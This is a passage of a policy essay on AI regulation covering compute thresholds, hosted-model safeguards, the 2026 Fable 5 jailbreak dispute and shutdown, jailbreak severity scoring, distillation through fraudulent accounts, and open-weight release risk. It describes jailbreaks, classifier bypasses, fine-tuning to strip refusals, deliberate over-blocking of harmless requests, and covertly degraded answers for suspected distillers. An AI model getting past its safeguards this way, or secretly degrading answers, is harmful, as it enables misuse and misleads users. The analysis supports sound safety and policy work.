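The V3 figure also supports Hooker's argument, because V3 competed with leading American models at a third of the European threshold. Ranking by training compute can even put one company's models in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model from earlier that year.

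The threshold may also catch too many models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Iyngkaran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that there would be 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. These counts rely heavily on estimates because many companies do not publish their training compute.

### Two kinds of mistake

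Missing a dangerous model can be much worse than burdening a harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the duties cost a developer $1 million per model and that, for a dangerous model, they reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million. Covering a group of models is then worthwhile if more than one in a hundred of them is dangerous. On these numbers, a regulator could set the threshold low enough that 98 of every 100 models it covers are harmless.

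If crossing the threshold instead meant a licensing delay that cost $50 million, half the models above it would have to be dangerous for the same benefit to justify the cost. So a crude threshold is easier to defend when the duties it triggers are light, as they are in all three laws. The European rules also let a developer argue that its model is harmless, which reduces the cost of covering it by mistake.

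Ball and Ramakrishnan point out another problem with a threshold that catches too many models. Governments have few technical experts, and an agency that has to read several hundred reports may overlook the one on a dangerous model. Each harmless model above the threshold makes this a little more likely. This risk seems a stronger objection than the paperwork required of developers, at least while their duties remain light.

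Missing a model also matters less than it seems if these duties would have done little to reduce its risks. A report to California doesn't stop a terrorist from misusing a model that anyone can download. The state loses early information, which matters most when nobody else is testing the model.

### Moving the line

The simplest fix is to change the threshold. The European Commission can do this without new legislation, and under the AI Act it must take better algorithms and hardware into account. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this.

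It is hard to say whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. To keep covering models with the same capability, a 10^26 threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, and it would then cover many more models. To keep covering only the most advanced developers, it would have to rise. Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets applies here, since one threshold cannot track both.

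California's legislature chose to target the frontier because it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leaders. It acknowledged in its findings that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. A relative threshold works better than a fixed one for targeting the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker also recommended a threshold that moves with the field. The disadvantage is that a company could fall under the rule, or out of it, because of what a competitor did.

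Pachocki suggests pacing AI development by loss instead of compute. Companies would agree on common limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger runs, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute count. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, companies held back on pre-training would push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods.

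Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would carry over neatly, because companies under a cap would put much more effort into other ways of improving their models. Still, halving the pace would double the time available to prepare for each new capability. Loss is also harder to use in a law than compute, because companies use different test texts and split text into pieces differently, and nobody can measure it until training has begun.

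Capability tests come closer than compute to measuring what governments care about. The AI Act defines systemic risk by capability and uses compute only as a presumption, and Heim and Koessler's filter relies on tests for the later sorting. Tests cannot replace the filter, though, because a developer can run them only on a model that already exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and about what results should cause alarm. This disagreement makes it hard to base a legal trigger on test results.

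### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that would decide coverage by company instead of by model. It would cover large companies at the frontier, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems.

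Regulating developers rather than individual models would cover o1-mini because OpenAI made it. It would also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as employees sabotaging safety systems or leaking valuable algorithms. And nobody would have to decide whether a failed training run counts towards a model's total compute, or how to treat a model trained with little compute whose design came from one that used more.

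California's law already partly works this way. It singles out large companies by revenue, but only those that have also trained a model above 10^26 operations, and most of their duties concern only models above that threshold. The law encourages but does not require them to report incidents with smaller models. Its whistleblower protections are broader, covering employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model. A spending test would also cover a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, which the revenue test misses.

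Regulating developers works well while the most dangerous models come from the biggest spenders. It would do less about a company that spends little and builds a dangerous model from published methods or by copying a stronger model's answers. Of the three laws, only the European one covers that case. It lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Using that power requires someone to test models that were not selected by a compute threshold, as Britain's AI Security Institute does when it measures the hacking abilities of open-weight models.

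## What do restrictions on hosted models achieve if they can be bypassed?

The company that hosts a model decides who can use it and for what, whatever duties the law places on developers. People get around the company's restrictions in two main ways. Some write prompts that get the model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Others get access under false names and use the model's answers to train their own.

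### The layers around a hosted model

Anthropic, for example, combines safeguards on Fable 5 with limits on who may use which model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic also does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also searches past conversations for signs of misuse and cuts off attackers it finds. To do this, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic concedes that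 this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. A company may pay a penetration tester to break into its network and report the weaknesses, and the tester's requests look much like an attacker's. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
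|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow |

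The classifiers block many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million coding requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A narrow classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones. A broader classifier catches 99 and wrongly blocks 20,000. It therefore blocks about 2,100 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. This could be worthwhile if one of the nine additional harmful requests would have led to an attack on a hospital. The wrongly blocked requests also matter less if Opus 4.8 can answer them nearly as well.

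A broad classifier can also let a developer release a model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice to let through more harmless work.

### What hosting makes possible

A developer that hosts its model can notice misuse, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these once people have the weights. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with the weights can also switch off any separate monitoring system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

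A bypass of a hosted model may be temporary because the developer can fix it, whereas an attacker only has to remove an open-weight model's safeguards once. Suppose a developer finds and fixes each universal jailbreak within a week, so that an attacker who wants access to the hosted model all year needs 52 of them. He spends less than nine hours a year on this if each jailbreak takes ten minutes to find, but 364 hours, or about nine working weeks, if each takes seven hours.

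### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

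Axios' *Scoop* quotes an unnamed official on the government's reasons. Another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos had alarmed the administration. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which the official thought might happen within a few weeks.

The official's account differs from others, in which the jailbreak was of Fable 5. The difference matters because Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the Amazon researcher's finding on to the government.

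Anthropic replied the same day that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though nobody had done so in thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. It aimed to ensure that any jailbreak would either unlock only a specific behaviour or take a lot of resources to find, and to catch the ones that worked through monitoring. Anthropic thought that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every company. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

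Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the Amazon report with Amazon and the government. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed the classifiers in their safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless, but had not unlocked the capabilities that make the underlying model dangerous.

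The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic says it will try to reduce these mistaken blocks.

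On this evidence, attackers could still get from other models whatever the shutdown withheld. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted, but the government's decision to lift them suggests that it found the evidence persuasive. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government could not have been sure of this on 12 June. A jailbreak that works on one task may be the first sign of one that works on many, and a few days' pause while experts check would be a small loss if the danger were real. But the testers worked for the same department that issued the order and already had an arrangement with Anthropic to test models before release. They could have tried the flaws from the Amazon report on older models before anyone shut off Fable 5.

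Gaining a few weeks to strengthen government systems is a better argument for the order, because it does not depend on how serious the jailbreak was. Toner makes the same argument for delay. But the order also took the models away from people strengthening systems elsewhere. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. The European Union had gained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later.

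Export law was also a poor tool for the problem. Reddie explains that it governs goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas Fable 5's weights never left the United States and foreigners only sent requests to the model. An export licence can specify who may use a model, but the Amazon report was about what the model would do for any user, American or foreign. Anthropic's new classifier addressed that behaviour directly.

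### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the AI industry had no agreed way to measure that. Ordinary software flaws have a common scoring system, which helps companies decide what to fix first. Anthropic is drafting a similar system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, together with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose report started the dispute. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

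| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools and weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

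The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities, and a jailbreak that is twice as powerful and twice as easy to use is roughly four times as dangerous. The assessors can raise the level above what the scores imply, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

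If a jailbreak adds no capability, it gets level 0 without further scoring. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score zero too, if Anthropic's tests are right.

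The capability-gain score measures how much a developer's own model adds to the danger, but it is a poor measure of the danger from all models together. If five companies each relax their safeguards because the other four models will already do the task, none of them adds much danger, but an attacker can choose among five models. A government that wants to reduce the total danger has to assess all the models together.

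It also matters who scores jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone how long to spend on a fix, and do not promise to act. He says only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Anthropic has since opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but a company that scores jailbreaks in its own product has a reason to score them low.

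### How much work a jailbreak takes

Britain's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Once jailbroken, a model answers forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. The safeguards therefore help mainly by making those answers take more time and effort to get.

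The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, against requests that could help someone misuse biology. An expert got past the older model's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a method that the experts had to invent. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement between model generations. But the institute did not name the two models, so part of the difference could reflect differences between companies.

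The protection is uneven, too. Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, reports that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers had put most of their effort into biology, where there are also fewer innocent uses to protect. In a public competition, differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in how well models resisted attack. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

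More recent evidence is mixed. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May the institute's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Fable 5, however, went through thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. These figures are hard to compare because one is a total across many testers and the other is one expert's time to success, and because the testers worked on different subjects.

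A government or a well-funded gang can easily spare seven hours of an expert's time. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the safeguards may stop many of the people who most need a model's help. That protection lasts only until an expert publishes a method of bypassing the safeguards, so how fast developers respond is as important as how long the first bypass takes. Far fewer measurements of developers' response times are public.

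Outside testers also need a company's agreement to measure the safeguards of a model it has not yet released. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, cite a Financial Times report from September that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test its latest model before release.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gets around a different restriction, the developer's control over who has an account. The person asking the questions may want nothing harmful, so the classifiers are not meant to block them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Two of them, Moonshot and MiniMax, were especially interested in agentic tasks, in which a model works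 through many steps with software tools.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding | 130 to 325 billion |

The last column uses Nathan Lambert's assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Lambert works on open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects.

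These laboratories got around Anthropic's block on China by buying access from resellers who run networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match. Patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one question, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, revealed the campaigns.

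Just Security notes that Google found similar attempts against its Gemini models, and that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

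The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

SecureWorld also describes a resale market where Chinese customers can buy access to American models for a fraction of the official price, so the regional blocks have not made access more expensive. Smuggled Nvidia chips, by contrast, cost more than the official price. The discount suggests that the resellers run little risk or have found a cheaper source, such as flat-rate subscriptions shared among many customers. The blocks still give developers grounds to ban the accounts they find, and the search for those accounts has shown which laboratories were copying what. Anthropic caught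 MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, and saw it switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

### China's reply and the cost of policing

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. Chen and Li reported in the state newspaper Global Times that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

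Officials from both countries had already discussed the matter privately in Chengdu that month. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The reply is right that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, and the American agencies accept this too. The dispute is about access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors, and the laboratories allegedly used false accounts to get round the terms and the regional blocks. Distillation itself is legal, though, and breaking a company's terms is not the same as breaking the law.

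Stricter policing would affect honest customers. The agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every customer wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and have no way to find out. A programmer whom Fable 5's classifier blocks by mistake at least gets a notice and can complain. A business that sends many similar requests, as distillers do, could get worse answers for months without knowing it.

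### How much distillation has narrowed the gap

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan took the distillation campaigns seriously but said they could not fully explain the progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese researchers publish real innovations.

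Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The much larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax could have meaningfully improved their models, but he doubts that distillation is crucial even for them. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts at a task can't replace a model's own, so a lab still needs its own chips and software.

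A developer who does this work at the American AI company Zyphra agrees, explaining in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning. Laboratories distil because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write examples, but Chinese companies could pay experts if they had to.

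This may understate what a stronger model can contribute. According to Anthropic, laboratories also used Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers, which are then used to reinforce the student model's better attempts. A laboratory that gets its tasks and grades from a stronger model avoids some of the hardest work, even though its own model still has to attempt the tasks.

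Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute a laboratory needs several-fold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so a saving of that size would narrow the gap without closing it. If the saving were fourfold, for instance, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had two-fifths.

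Narrow skills seem to be easier to copy than broad knowledge. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. A distilled model can therefore look closer to its teacher on some popular tests than it is in general use.

Anthropic argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that export controls on chips don't work, when much of that progress came from distilling American models. It adds that distilling on a large scale also requires advanced chips. Anthropic supports the export controls and competes with these laboratories, so it has reasons to stress distillation. But Lambert, who doubts that distillation is crucial, also describes it as a way to get more compute without buying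 chips, since the American company's servers produce the answers. If so, getting around the restrictions on hosted models also weakens the chip controls.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without distillation. The official's claim that distillation is the main reason for their quality seems too strong, because a laboratory still has to do much of the work itself. But MiniMax probably gained something from it, since a company does not usually organise 13 million exchanges through false accounts for a trivial benefit.

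### What better enforcement could do

Reducing the number of exchanges may not help much. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. On Lambert's assumption about the length of an exchange, that is 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges, so Anthropic would have had to stop 97% to 99% of MiniMax's requests to keep it below that number. Some projects need far fewer. AsiaOne describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who in 2024 turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training material for an Alibaba model, and no monitoring system is likely to detect so few questions.

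Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects detection to improve and argued in April that models built on distillation may then lose their abilities over time. A finished model does not get worse when its maker loses access to the teacher model, but its successor might fall behind. According to Interconnect, a different newsletter from Lambert's, even a complete cut-off would be only a temporary setback. Independent laboratories would suffer most, and large technology companies with plenty of their own data would suffer less.

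Lambert thinks that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible as long as companies sell access through an API, and that restricting chips would achieve far more. A developer could offer its best models only through its own apps, where bulk copying is harder, but Lambert expects no leading laboratory to give up its API business. A developer can also keep its strongest model for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This works better than policing accounts because other laboratories can't buy the model's answers to distil, but everyone else who isn't selected loses access too.

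The two kinds of bypass can also reinforce each other. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards. Moonshot and Z.ai both publish their models' weights, so someone Claude refuses may be able to ask a model trained partly on Claude's outputs. No developer can patch or withdraw a downloaded copy of that model.

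## Does holding back open weights help if similar models are available?

Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so one release ends the restriction on that capability everywhere, however careful other developers are. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and takedown requests didn't stop the copies from spreading. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites the case as evidence that limits on who may download weights are hard to enforce.

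Users can also remove the safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. They trained it further, rewarding it for answering dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still do as well on general tests as before. Some users may not need to do this. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, American and British government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which took part in the tests, warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from such models, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

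### "Somebody else will release it"

Publishing weights cannot be undone, so a developer has a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm if published, and that six months of testing would show whether it would. Publishing now carries an expected harm of $100 million, so the developer should wait if the delay costs $20 million in lost benefits.

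People who think restraint is pointless reply that another developer will publish a similar model in the meantime. Let q be the probability of that. Waiting then prevents the harm only with probability 1 − q, so it is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × p × H > c,

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm it would do and c the cost of waiting. In the example, waiting pays unless q is above 80%. The formula even understates the case for waiting, because it gives no credit for the months before the other developer publishes.

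The value of q depends on how many developers could publish and how likely each is to do so. Suppose five have comparable models, and each would independently publish within six months with a probability of 50%. If one holds back, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%, so its restraint is nearly useless. If the probability is 20% each, the chance is 59%, and holding back is worthwhile. This is a weakest-link problem because the least cautious developer can make such a model available to everyone.

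The argument that holding back is pointless can also be self-fulfilling. Each of the five developers could publish because it expects the others to, and all would turn out to be right. Had they all held back, the capability would have stayed restricted. So the argument may be sound advice for one company but a poor reason for inaction by a government that can bind several of them.

No single government can currently bind every developer of open models. The best ones come from China, and American ones trail by some months. But China may not always let its companies release models freely. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October Beijing proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on tools that use AI to find software flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, they will apply to the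 companies whose releases make restraint elsewhere look pointless.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

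Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size in August, when OpenAI had been withholding its model for six months. They built it from OpenAI's description with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI and its partners used the time to study the models. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text, and the full model scored 6.9 out of 10, against 6.7 for the next-largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

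Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2. They were probably right, since the model wrote poorly by later standards, and the delay therefore prevented little harm. But the staged release let OpenAI measure how much each larger version would add to what was already public before publishing that version, which a developer that publishes everything at once can't do. After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its language models on its own servers until it published gpt-oss in August 2025.

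### When does a release add risk?

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it and applied them to two kinds of misuse as examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, alone or working for a state | People targeting acquaintances or celebrities |
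| Existing risk | Automated tools for finding flaws are already common | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist |
| Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first | Platforms can remove the images |
| What open models add | No known successful use by early 2024 | Users can tune a model to produce images of a particular person |
| Ease of defence | AI also helps defenders | Hard, because the models run on a laptop or phone |
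| Uncertainties | Whether defenders keep access to the best tools | Models already published will remain in use |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for making non-consensual intimate images. It also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some steps of its risk assessment framework. These gaps don't make the studies wrong, but they help explain why people had reached such different conclusions about the same models.

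The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date because GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, so this is a reason to repeat the assessment for each release rather than a fault in the method.

A release clearly adds risk when it is the first open model at its level, as Kimi K3 was. On a test of writing exploits, K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June, scored 24%, according to TechInformed and the US standards agency NIST. K3 was still far behind the closed models. In 41 tasks on the engine that runs web code in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of them on average.

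A model that is no more capable than its predecessors can still add risk if it is cheaper to run. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Holding them in memory would take 20 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000, although a user could rent the chips or compress the weights. The larger version of gpt-oss fits on one H100. A model of that size with K3's hacking ability would make that ability available to many more people.

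A release can also make a capability easier to adapt. Some developers publish a version of the model from before its safety training, so a malicious user doesn't have to undo that training. Test scores don't measure this ease of adaptation. Wallace and colleagues concede that they judged marginal risk by scores alone, and that how easy a model is to run or train further might matter too.

Comparing each release only with existing open models can hide a large change made in small steps. If each new model is 5% more capable than the best open one before it, every developer can say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model is 63% more capable than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider the total risk as well. Kapoor and colleagues name two other limits of their framework. It gives no way to weigh risks against benefits,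 and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The second limit is a particular problem for open weights, because a developer that discovers a new danger after publishing them can't take them back.

### The trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the obvious comparison is with what a novice can already do using the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The study took place between June and August 2025. The models ran without the classifiers that usually block dangerous biology requests, so they were a fair stand-in for open models of the same ability.

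The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them grew human cells successfully, against 55% of the internet group, though that difference could just about be chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results make a very large effect unlikely,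 but a moderate one is still plausible.

The result from Hong and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the models people use now. Participants struggled to join pieces of DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the models to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Today's novices are more used to AI, and since open models trail closed ones by only months, the best open models are probably well ahead of anything the participants had. Hong and colleagues say their result is not a worst-case estimate.

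The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Its results don't show how much AI helps people with some training, who might benefit more because they can spot the AI's mistakes.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

Besides removing gpt-oss's refusals, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They played the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" risk level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating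 known biological threats.

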